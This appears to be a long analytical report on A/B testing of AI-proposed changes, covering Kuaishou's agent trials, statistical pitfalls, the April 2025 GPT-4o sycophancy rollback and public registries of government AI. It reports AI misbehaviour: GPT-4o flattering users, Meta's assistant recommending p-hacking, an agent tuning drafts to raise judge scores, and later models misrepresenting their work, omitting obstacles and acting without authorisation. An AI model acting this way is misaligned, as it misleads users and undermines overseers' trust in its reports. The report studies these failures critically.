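utility = sum over core metrics of (weight × change) − λ × sum over guardrails of (weight × decline)

A guardrail metric that rises counts as zero decline, so a gain in live-stream sales cannot make up for lost watching time. The number λ sets how heavily declines count. The agent also multiplies each change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1, so that noisy results count for less.

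In the second round, sales rose by 2.566%, but all four guardrail metrics fell, by 1.370 percentage points in total. If λ and all the weights are 1, the utility is 2.566 − 1.370 = 1.196. If λ is 2 and the weights stay at 1, the utility is −0.174, and the strategy looks worse than making no change. Jiang and colleagues do not publish the values they used, so outsiders can't tell how much watching time Kuaishou would give up for a sale.

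### The five rounds and the expert's strategy

| Strategy | Time taken | Change in sales value | Interval | Average change in guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, round 1 | 1 day | +1.123% | −3.38 to 5.62 | −0.405% |
| AI, round 2 | 1 day | +2.566% | 0.20 to 4.93 | −0.343% |
| AI, round 3 | 2 days | +2.902% | 0.38 to 5.43 | +0.198% |
| AI, round 4 | 2 days | +3.253% | 1.41 to 5.10 | +0.166% |
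| AI, round 5 | 2 days | +4.829% | 2.38 to 7.27 | +0.342% |
| Expert, final version | 14 days for ten rounds | +2.679% | −0.22 to 5.58 | −0.076% |

Jiang and colleagues do not state the confidence level of their intervals. If these are 95% intervals, there is good evidence that the AI strategies led to more sales than the existing system during the tests. The gain in round 5 is nearly four standard errors above zero, which is still significant after correcting for five tests. The average gain across all five rounds, weighted toward the more precise results, is 3.2%, with an interval from 2.1% to 4.3%.

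The evidence that the AI beat the expert is much weaker. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 1.25 points for the last AI strategy and 1.48 for the expert's. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(1.25² + 1.48²) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The AI's lead of 2.15 points is only slightly larger than this. Its 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to +5.9, and two equally good strategies would produce a gap of at least 2.15 points, in either direction, about 27% of the time. If the published intervals are 90% intervals, the lead is even less certain.

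Some of the other measures favour the expert, whose strategy raised the number of orders from short videos by 2.250% (0.65 to 3.85). The last AI strategy raised it by 1.053% (−0.43 to 2.54). Since the AI strategy raised sales value much more than orders, its average order must have been worth nearly 4% more. The AI may have learned to promote more expensive goods, but a few large purchases can also do this in a short test.

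Jiang and colleagues also say that the agent worked 1.75 times as fast as the expert, taking 8 days to the expert's 14. But the agent's rounds were longer on average (1.6 days, compared with 1.4), so it saved time only by doing half as many. This was one run of the agent against one expert's strategy, and another expert might have done better or worse.

### Guardrails that might have fallen

The intervals for the last strategy's four guardrail metrics all include zero, so the claimed "positive gains across all guardrail metrics" are true only of the estimates. The intervals were −0.08% to +0.23% for watching time, −0.43% to +2.05% for live-stream sales, −0.38% to +0.76% for platform sales, and −0.01% to +0.59% for platform orders. The test therefore did not establish that Kuaishou sold more overall. Some of the extra sales from short videos may have replaced sales elsewhere in the app.

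A guardrail does not have to improve, but a company should check that it has not fallen too far. The usual method is a non-inferiority test, in which the company sets the largest decline it would accept and then requires the whole interval to lie above that limit. The last strategy passes on all four guardrails with a limit of 0.5%, but with a limit of 0.3% it fails on live-stream sales and platform sales, because the data can't rule out larger declines. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) reports simulations in which a metric that had fallen by the full limit wrongly passed such a test about 5% of the time.

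These tests also need enough users, because a harmless strategy can fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent guardrails, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Companies may therefore want some flexibility in how they apply guardrails. *AgentX* (2026) describes another AI system at Kuaishou, in which only severe declines block a strategy outright. People review moderate declines and can approve a strategy whose gain is large enough.

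No AI round took more than two days, so none of the tests covered a full week of shopping. Two days is also too short to show whether shoppers return the goods or grow tired of the new recommendations.

### The winner's curse in live tests

The 4.829% that Jiang and colleagues report in their abstract is the highest of five results. If all five strategies had really raised sales by 3.2%, the highest of five measurements this noisy would average about 4.9%. The published results are therefore compatible with an agent that found a good strategy in the first round and never improved on it.

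The five results don't settle whether the strategies improved from round to round. The results rose every round, and five equally good strategies would come out in ascending order only about 1% of the time. However, a straight line fitted to the results rises by 0.7 points a round, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.6, which includes zero. The rule for stopping also matters, because someone who keeps trying until a result looks good enough will tend to finish on the highest one.

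*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), which uses data from Meta, attributes overestimated benefits to companies using the same experiment to choose a change and to estimate its benefit. The bias is larger when statistical power is lower. On average, estimates that reach significance are about 12% too high at 80% power and more than twice the true effect at 20% power.

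In one extreme case, GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B tests, reported that a new web page raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337% (p = 0.009). The test had 157 visitors, of whom 3 took the action on the old page and 12 on the new one. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate that detecting even a large improvement of 10% would have taken more than 41,000 visitors per page. They had worked on tens of thousands of tests at companies such as Microsoft and Airbnb and had never seen a gain anywhere near 337%.

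Large replications confirm that published gains tend to be too high. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight tests of popular design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users each. All eight effects were much smaller than previously reported. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was in the opposite direction. Even these tests were too small to measure revenue per user well, so the team had to use measures such as clicks.

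One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of similar past changes. It uses the same formula as for the research ideas, with the test result in place of the reviewers' score. Suppose the true effects of strategies at Kuaishou average zero and have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The reliability of the last AI result is then 1/(1 + 1.25²) = 0.39, so the best estimate of its effect is 0.39 × 4.829% = 1.9%. The expert's result shrinks to 0.8%. If the standard deviation is two points instead, the estimates are 3.5% and 1.7%. The AI's estimate is higher in both cases, but by less than the published 2.15 points. Kuaishou could estimate this standard deviation from its own past tests.

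*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates choosing the best version from estimating what it will earn. A company that only has to choose between two equally well-tested versions can pick the one with the higher result without this correction. It needs the corrected estimate to forecast revenue or decide whether the change justifies its cost.

The best remedy is a new test with different users. Kuaishou could run the last AI strategy against the expert's on the same days, giving each 10% of traffic. At the precision of round 5, a true gap of 2.15 points would take at least five days to detect with 80% power, so a full week would be sensible. A true gap of one point would take more than three weeks.

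### Early stopping and repeated attempts

Checking a test before it ends is harmless if nobody acts on the result, and it can reveal a serious fault. But if the company stops the test at the first significant result, checking five times at equal intervals raises the false-positive rate for a change that has no effect from 5% to about 14%, and checking ten times raises it to about 19%.

A company that wants the option of stopping a test early can use a stricter threshold at every check instead of fixing the test's length in advance. With five checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they fixed the length of each test beforehand.

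Testing one version after another creates the same problem as testing many subgroups. If a company counts only significant improvements as wins, a useless change has a 2.5% chance of winning an ordinary test. The chance that at least one useless version wins is 12% with five versions and 22% with ten, the number the expert tried. To correct for this, the company can divide the significance threshold by the number of versions, or search freely and then test only the final choice on new users.

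Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, find that the usual 0.05 significance threshold may be too conservative in some settings, because a company should weigh how much harm each type of mistake would do. They suggest that the threshold may be popular partly because it offers rough protection when teams keep testing new variants. A useless ranking change does little damage if it costs nothing to maintain and the company can easily remove it. Such a change is more harmful in a system like A/B Agent, which stores its results and uses them to write later strategies.

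### Why many proposals need stricter tests

A 2.5% false-positive rate does not mean that only 2.5% of wins are false. Suppose that an AI system writes 1,000 ideas, 10% of them work, and a company tests each one with 80% power. Of the 100 good ideas, 80 win. Of the 900 useless ones, about 22 win by chance. The company therefore has 102 apparent wins, and about 22% of them are false. In general:

share of wins that are false = α(1 − s) / (α(1 − s) + power × s)

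Here s is the share of ideas that work and α is the chance that a useless idea wins. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* applies this formula to the success rates that several companies have published, mostly for ideas from people:

| Source | Ideas that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
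| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

These rates are approximate because companies count success in different ways and nobody knows which ideas truly worked. Kohavi (2012), for example, quotes a figure that about 10% of the roughly 12,000 experiments Google ran in 2009 led to business changes. Success rates also depend on how much a company has already improved its product, since a well-tuned search engine offers fewer easy gains than a new website.

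AI ideas at Kuaishou succeeded about as often as human ideas at these companies. AgentX produced 374 ideas in three weeks, of which 106 passed a review, 100 reached a live test and ten won. If the tests had 80% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, about two of those ten wins would be false. Kuaishou's engineers got 5.1% of their ideas to full release, compared with 2.7% for AgentX. But each running copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at a time, while an engineer ran 1.5.

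Running more tests produces more false wins, even if their share stays the same, and makes totals less reliable. *AgentX* reports that its winning strategies in the main feed increased time spent in the app by a combined 0.561%. If that figure is the sum of the estimates from the winning tests, it is probably too high. *MUSE* (2025), which reviews research on this bias, notes that counting only significant experiments can inflate the total. Kuaishou could check the figure by keeping a small group of users on the old recommendations and comparing them with everyone else after a few months.

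Stricter tests reduce the share of wins that are false. In the example with 1,000 ideas, lowering the two-sided threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the false wins from 22 to between four and five. With the same number of users, power falls to about 59%, so the company misses 21 more good ideas. It needs about 50% more users per test to avoid this loss.

Repeating only the winning tests requires less testing than enlarging all 1,000. The company runs about 102 more tests and keeps an idea only if it wins again, which leaves about 64 good ideas and fewer than one useless one. Ron Kohavi, who led work on search at Airbnb, wrote in a comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that the search team used a threshold of 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. This rule also retests promising ideas that narrowly missed the threshold.

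### How well AI judges predicted the results

Companies would need fewer live tests if AI judges could identify good ideas beforehand. Jiang and colleagues compared a separate language model's scores for strategies with the strategies' results in A/B tests. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship between the two, and 1 would mean a perfect one.

| Score | Correlation with live results | Chance of scoring a winner above a loser |
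|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.742 | 88% |
| Strength of evidence | 0.609 | 84% |
| Completeness | 0.527 | 82% |
| Feasibility | 0.488 | 77% |
| Overall | 0.668 | 87% |

In the last column, winners are strategies that improved the core metric and losers are those that made it worse. The judge also scored novelty, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how well the novelty scores predicted results.

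A judge this good would be a useful filter. In the example with 1,000 ideas, suppose the scores of good and useless ideas follow bell curves and the judge ranks a good idea above a useless one 87% of the time. If the company sets the passing score so that 80 of the 100 good ideas pass, about 200 of the 900 useless ones also pass. The success rate among ideas that reach a live test rises from 10% to about 28%, which also reduces the share of false wins. Most of the ideas that pass still don't work, so the company has to test them live.

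The published correlation may not apply to new AI strategies. Jiang and colleagues do not say how many strategies they compared. With 20, the 95% interval for the overall correlation would run from about 0.3 to 0.86, and with 100, from 0.54 to 0.77. The strategies that improved the core metric had an average overall score of 6.0, whereas A/B Agent's proposals in the offline evaluation averaged 8.1. Even if the judge's scores reliably distinguish a 4 from a 6, they may not distinguish an 8 from a 9. The agent also revises its drafts to raise their scores from judges that use the same criteria, and those scores can rise without the strategy increasing sales.

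*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines AI judges that predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test. Such a judge can be highly accurate and still not help anyone choose between pages. Published collections of these tests consist mostly of successes, so a judge that always picks the new page is right 75% to 85% of the time. At a company where 10% of ideas work, a judge that always predicts failure is right 90% of the time.

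### Checking offline scores against experiments

Spotify argues that companies should use AI judges to discard weak ideas before an experiment, and then use the experiment to check the judges. After each A/B test, the team has the judge score both versions and checks whether users responded better to the one that scored higher. If the scores improved but user outcomes did not, the judge is measuring something users don't care about. Judges can also miss real improvements. Spotify cites coding tests by the company Qodo, which showed no gain from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 although the model had become much better at longer tasks.

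*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives a rule for deciding which changes can skip the live test. The team needs a record of past experiments showing that changes that raised the judge's score also tended to improve the live result. Agreement between the judge and human reviewers is not enough. Random error in both measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is, so the rule corrects for that error. The team then releases a change without a live test only if the predicted risk that it does harm or brings no benefit is below a set limit.

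Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, tried the method on 183 changes from an archive of tests by the website Upworthy. Offline scores were only weakly related to live results, although both were measured precisely, and the rule sent every change to a live test. A judge can also prefer the worse version if it assesses one version more accurately than the other. For example, a judge that overlooks mistakes in fluent text may prefer a new version that is more fluent but less accurate.

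Users also react to a change in ways that fixed test cases cannot capture. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) studies this for chatbots, whose users may ask different questions when the model changes. An offline comparison uses the same questions for both models, so it can rank them differently than a live test would.

### AI assistants that analyse the tests

AI systems now also help people interpret A/B tests, which can make some of the statistical problems worse. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Meta that retrieves results and investigates faults but leaves the launch decision to people. In one case, the assistant found in ten minutes that a metric was counting some data twice, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

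Language models can invent numbers, so the assistant only chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code calculates every figure. A report template rejects any table that does not come from a real calculation. The assistant's answers were noticeably less accurate when it drafted them for a staff forum without such a template.

In several sessions, the assistant recommended p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. For example, it suggested leaving out days when a change had done badly. Some employees asked for this directly, with questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" In a four-week test of a change that has no effect, the chance that at least one of the four separate weeks shows a significant gain is about 10%. Including overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further.

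Analysts could always search for a favourable result this way, but trying another metric or period used to take time and now takes seconds with the assistant. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches, for data excluded after the fact, and for tests that someone extended after seeing the results. Staff can still look at anything when they investigate a fault. For launch decisions, Daley and colleagues recommend using only the metrics, success criteria and test length the team set before the experiment.

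## The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test

A company can run a statistically sound A/B test and still release a worse product if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users preferred the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

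OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, is the source of most of the details below.

### How the update passed

OpenAI trains each update partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

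The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The A/B test also went well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Four of them said users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

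OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the user data than to these concerns, and it later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

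The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal in any case, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and also used thumbs-ups as one measure for judging A/B tests. A good result could show that the training had worked without showing that users were better off.

### Complaints and rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, people posted examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

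Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the original system prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI did not name this instruction as a cause in either of its accounts.

The public probably noticed the problem so quickly because people could compare answers. Someone who hears that his idea is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, because he cannot see that everyone else hears the same. Most users may still have liked the flattery. People who complain publicly are not a random sample, so their complaints do not prove that the A/B test misjudged the average user's reaction.

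The version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and one of these was the March version that OpenAI restored. An A/B test measures only the difference between the new version and the one already in use. If the one in use also flatters people, even a perfect test will understate how much the new one flatters them.

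### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early.

OpenAI had kept the first promise by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score in offline tests fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader marked the tests, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader counts as flattery.

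Outside research also suggests an improvement. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

It is less clear whether OpenAI still reports on sycophancy separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of deception and of mental-health conversations with simulated users, but it lists no section on sycophancy. The company may test for it under another heading.

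The best evidence for the second promise came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, tests had shown that the model misrepresented its work to users more often and acted without their authorisation. The problem wasn't flattery, and OpenAI was already under pressure from security incidents and lawsuits, but results about behaviour did stop a launch. Such results do not always stop one. OpenAI released two later models even though its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026 and quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

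### When approval can stand in for usefulness

The thumbs-up was a proxy outcome for a useful answer. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out two conditions under which testers can judge a change correctly from a proxy.

The first, called surrogacy, comes from Ross Prentice's work on clinical trials in the 1980s. The change must affect the real outcome only through the proxy. In practice, once a company knows whether a user approved of an answer, knowing which version wrote it should reveal nothing more about whether the answer was useful:

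expected usefulness given approval and version = expected usefulness given approval

The second condition, comparability, requires the link between approval and usefulness to be the same in the data where the company learned it as in the data where the company applies it.

An invented example with 1,000 answers from each version shows how flattery breaks both:

| | Old version | Flattering version |
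|---|---|---|
| Useful answers | 600 | 550 |
| Useful answers that users approve | 480 (80%) | 495 (90%) |
| Other answers that users approve | 120 (30%) | 225 (50%) |
| All approved answers | 600 | 720 |
| Share of approved answers that are useful | 80% | 69% |
| Share of unapproved answers that are useful | 30% | 20% |

The company has learned from the old version that 80% of approved answers and 30% of the rest are useful. It applies these rates to the new version and predicts 0.8 × 720 + 0.3 × 280 = 660 useful answers, a rise of 60. The number of useful answers has actually fallen by 50. A larger A/B test would only measure the rise in approval more precisely.

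Approval is a better proxy for usefulness when a change makes answers more useful without flattering users. If the old version improved to 700 useful answers and users kept approving answers as they had before, they would approve 650, and the company would predict 625 useful ones. Surrogacy still fails because approval is a noisy sign of usefulness, but the company would underestimate a gain instead of mistaking a loss for one. A proxy can therefore predict the right direction for a series of ordinary updates and then fail on one that changes why people approve.

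Return visits have the same weakness. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People may also return because they are lonely and the chatbot is always kind. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the finding still makes frequent use a doubtful sign of benefit. Similarly, AI advice in the Penda trial improved clinicians' notes without clearly improving patients' health.

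### Simulated users

Some companies want to replace the people in an A/B test with language models that simulate users. A simulated click is then a proxy for a human click and has to meet the same two conditions.

Persson and colleagues tested this on the Upworthy Research Archive, which Schultzberg also used to study AI judges. The archive contains 32,487 experiments from 2013 to 2015, in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. Persson and colleagues picked 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate ten times, and averaged the predictions.

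Questions lowered the human click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a fall of 0.045 points, which was in the right direction but only 39% as large.

Calibration uses past human results to correct such predictions. Suppose that headlines with a predicted click rate of 1.0% really got 1.2%, and those with a predicted 1.2% got 1.7%. If the model now predicts 1.0% for one new headline and 1.2% for another, the calibrated difference is 0.5 points instead of 0.2. Persson and colleagues fitted this correction in three ways, always leaving out the experiment they were predicting:

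| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Simulation, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Simulation, straight-line correction | −0.056 | 48% |
| Simulation, gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Simulation, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two corrections are flexible methods that do not assume a straight-line relationship. The claim in the paper's abstract that they close the gap means only that the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. For the random forest, the 95% interval runs from no gap to a gap of more than four-fifths of the human effect. The results also come from a single type of change on one website.

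Calibration works for a new headline only if surrogacy and comparability both hold. Surrogacy would fail if readers had grown tired of question headlines and the model's predictions did not reflect this. Comparability would fail if Facebook, the source of most of Upworthy's readers, changed its news feed so that a predicted 1.2% no longer corresponded to an actual 1.7%. Past experiments can show that surrogacy is false, but they cannot confirm it for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues point out that simulation is therefore hardest to justify where it would save the most testing.

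Testing with simulated users might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. Even a perfect simulation of how people press the thumbs-up button would have given the flattering version higher ratings. A company that uses simulated approval to estimate usefulness has to assume that simulated approval predicts human approval and that human approval predicts usefulness.

A safer approach is to use simulations to make a human test smaller. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that partly relies on a simulation to predict whether a change will help or harm. If the simulation predicts a gain, the company might allow a 3.75% chance of a false gain and a 1.25% chance of a false loss, instead of 2.5% for each. The total stays at 5%, and the test needs about 12% fewer users to detect a real gain with 80% power. If the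 prediction is wrong and the change causes an equally large loss, this smaller test has only about a 65% chance of detecting it, so it suits a main metric better than a guardrail metric.

### Longer tests, control groups and guardrails

In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer test lets the novelty of praise wear off and gives people time to find out whether the advice worked, but it also delays good updates. Even a six-month test of satisfaction might have favoured GPT-4o, because many people stayed attached to it for months. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash. OpenAI shut it down in February 2026, when 13 lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and other serious harm. Asking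 a random sample of users a month later what they did with the advice, and how it turned out, would come closer to measuring usefulness than asking whether they were satisfied.

Permanently keeping a small random group of users on an old version can reveal slow effects, as well as a rise in flattery over ten updates when each increase is too small to notice by itself. But the company has to keep running an outdated model, and people in the group miss real improvements. It would be wrong to withhold a safety fix from them just to preserve the comparison.

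Guardrail metrics track harms that the company already knows about, which may be rare. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the rule of 16, detecting a 50% rise in that rate takes about 114,000 users per group if the measurement is perfect. If the software also wrongly flags 0.5% of users, it takes about 760,000 per group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could easily have run a test of this size. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A company with 50,000 users could not detect such a rise. At any company, this kind of monitoring means analysing very private conversations.

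Guardrails can also conflict with commercial targets. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### When expert doubts should stop a release

No guardrail covers a harm that nobody has thought of, so OpenAI now says it may block a launch because of testers' impressions. Willison (2025), a software developer, saw OpenAI's use of "vibe checks" as more evidence that the whole industry relies on vibes. Expert hunches are often wrong. Most changes that reach an A/B test fail, and the specialists who predicted the result of METR's first coding trial were badly wrong. The GPT-4o testers are also a biased example, because their doubts became famous only after the doubts proved right.

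Suppose five in 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to four of those five but also to 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only four of their 23 objections would be correct. If every objection stopped a release permanently, the company would lose nearly five sound updates for each faulty one it avoided.

A temporary hold is much less disruptive. For example, five testers could write down their concerns separately, and if two of them describe the same problem with examples, the release would wait for up to a week. The company would have both versions answer 200 realistic messages and ask people who don't know which is which to pick the more flattering reply in each pair. If the versions are equally flattering, people should pick the new one about half the time. With 200 pairs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a version that people would pick 60% of the time. The company would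 block the release if people picked the new version at least 57% of the time, and would test more pairs if the result was slightly lower.

The GPT-4o testers also had an easier task than predicting what users would like. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the testers only had to judge whether the new version met that standard. This is closer to an audit, and a record of the testers' past objections would show how often they are right.

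## Public records of AI use and AI trials

OpenAI did not explain how its flattering update had passed an A/B test until users complained, and outsiders know about Kuaishou's tests because its engineers chose to publish them. Tests that ended without publicity are much harder to find. Learning how AI proposals usually turn out requires a record of every use or every test, whatever the result. Several governments now publish lists of their AI systems, and medicine has had public registries of trials for more than two decades.

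### The US federal inventory

Federal agencies in the United States have to list their AI uses every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, published the combined list for 2025 in April 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026), it contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, but only about half (1,818) are in use, either deployed or piloted. FedScoop reports that agencies had retired roughly 9%, or about 325. The remaining 1,470 or so are presumably still in development or purchase.

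The growth rate is also uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop gives nearly 70%, which implies about 2,120 uses in 2024. The two outlets probably used different versions of the 2024 list.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most research. It also lists 20 common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings and generating code. An agency only has to certify that it has these uses, unless a use is high-impact. A federal pilot like the British Copilot pilots could therefore appear as a few ticked boxes, with no description.

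Short pilots, often the ones that failed fastest, can be missing from the inventory. OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory and has since ended. If an agency starts a pilot in February, too late for one inventory, and abandons it in October, before the next, the pilot doesn't count as retired because it was never listed.

### Smart Check on the American form

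For each use it lists individually, an agency describes the problem the AI should solve, its outputs and its expected benefits. Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model shows how little this would tell a reader about results. If Amsterdam had been a federal agency in 2023, its answers might have looked like this:

| OMB's question | Possible answer for Smart Check | What a reader would still not know |
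|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Pilot | What result would end the pilot |
| Problem to solve | Choosing which welfare applications to investigate | How well caseworkers already did this |
| Expected benefits | Fewer needless investigations, fairer treatment | Whether the pilot delivered either |
| Outputs | A risk score, with a flag above 0.56 | How often the flags were right |
| Data used to train or evaluate the model | 3,400 past investigations | How well the model did on them |
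| Demographic variables used by the model | No gender, nationality or age | Whether its errors differed between groups |

OMB asks nine more questions about risk, but only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Agencies do not have to answer them for a high-impact pilot, even if it affects real applicants. The questions mostly concern whether a safeguard exists. For example, an agency states whether it tested the system before deployment, and it can truthfully answer yes even if the system did badly. None of the questions covers measured benefits or a comparison with the old process.

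A year later, the agency would change the stage to "retired". OMB does not ask why a use ended, and the agency can leave the use out of the following inventory. Amsterdam's real entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register also omits the results.

The share of AI uses that agencies retire is therefore a poor measure of failure. An agency might retire a useful tool because its budget shrank or a newer product replaced it, and it might keep a useless one for years because nobody checked whether it worked.

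The inventory is still useful for finding whom to ask. Agencies must provide a contact address for public inquiries, and OMB forbids them to withhold a use merely to avoid embarrassment. They must also publish a summary of each waiver that excuses a high-impact use from a risk requirement, with the justification. A journalist, or an agency considering a similar tool, can use this information to request the evaluation, if one exists.

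Agencies can also revise their inventories after release, so it helps to check the file's date. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its list on 10 February 2026, almost two weeks after OMB's deadline, and the current spreadsheet dates from May (EPA, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, 2026). OMB encourages such updates but does not tell agencies to mark what they changed.

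### British and Dutch transparency records

The UK keeps longer records on fewer systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires public bodies to explain how they use algorithms in decisions, who is responsible, and what they have done about the risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, counted 131 of these records in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

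The British template has fields for the process the tool replaced and for the model's performance, so a record can contain results. But performance usually means accuracy. A department could report that its software sorts 92% of letters into the right category without showing whether anyone gets a reply sooner. The requirement covers only tools that deal with members of the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so it excludes most uses of an office assistant.

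The Dutch register lists more than 1,300 algorithms, ten times as many as the British one, although the Netherlands has about a quarter of the UK's population. Estonia's central collection lists almost 170 AI uses from nearly 60 institutions. These totals are a poor guide to which government uses AI most, because they depend on which bodies have to report and what counts as an algorithm.

Many countries have no such record. Only six of the 36 OECD members in the study had a public register of algorithms. Thirteen had a central collection of AI uses, and in ten of those, agencies could choose whether to contribute. Agencies are probably more willing to volunteer projects that went well, so the optional collections may make government AI look better than it is.

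### How many governments measure results

The OECD also asked governments whether they had studied the financial or other effects of their AI. Of the 36 countries, 10 (28%) said they had done so for AI use cases. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and neither the United States nor Germany took part.

The chapter's key messages describe this as the share of countries reporting "any" measurement of AI use cases, which makes it easy to misread. The OECD's own country table covers four kinds of study:

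| What the government studied | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| A specific AI use | 9 |
| AI across one sector of government | 4 |
| AI across the whole government | 6 |
| Wider effects on society and the economy | 6 |

The first row of the table has nine countries instead of the ten in the text, and the OECD does not explain the difference. Some countries appear in more than one row. Of the 36 countries, 20 reported at least one kind of study, so some of the 26 governments not among the ten in the text had also measured something. The UK, for example, appears only in the row for AI across the whole government, even though the OECD praises its Copilot trials.

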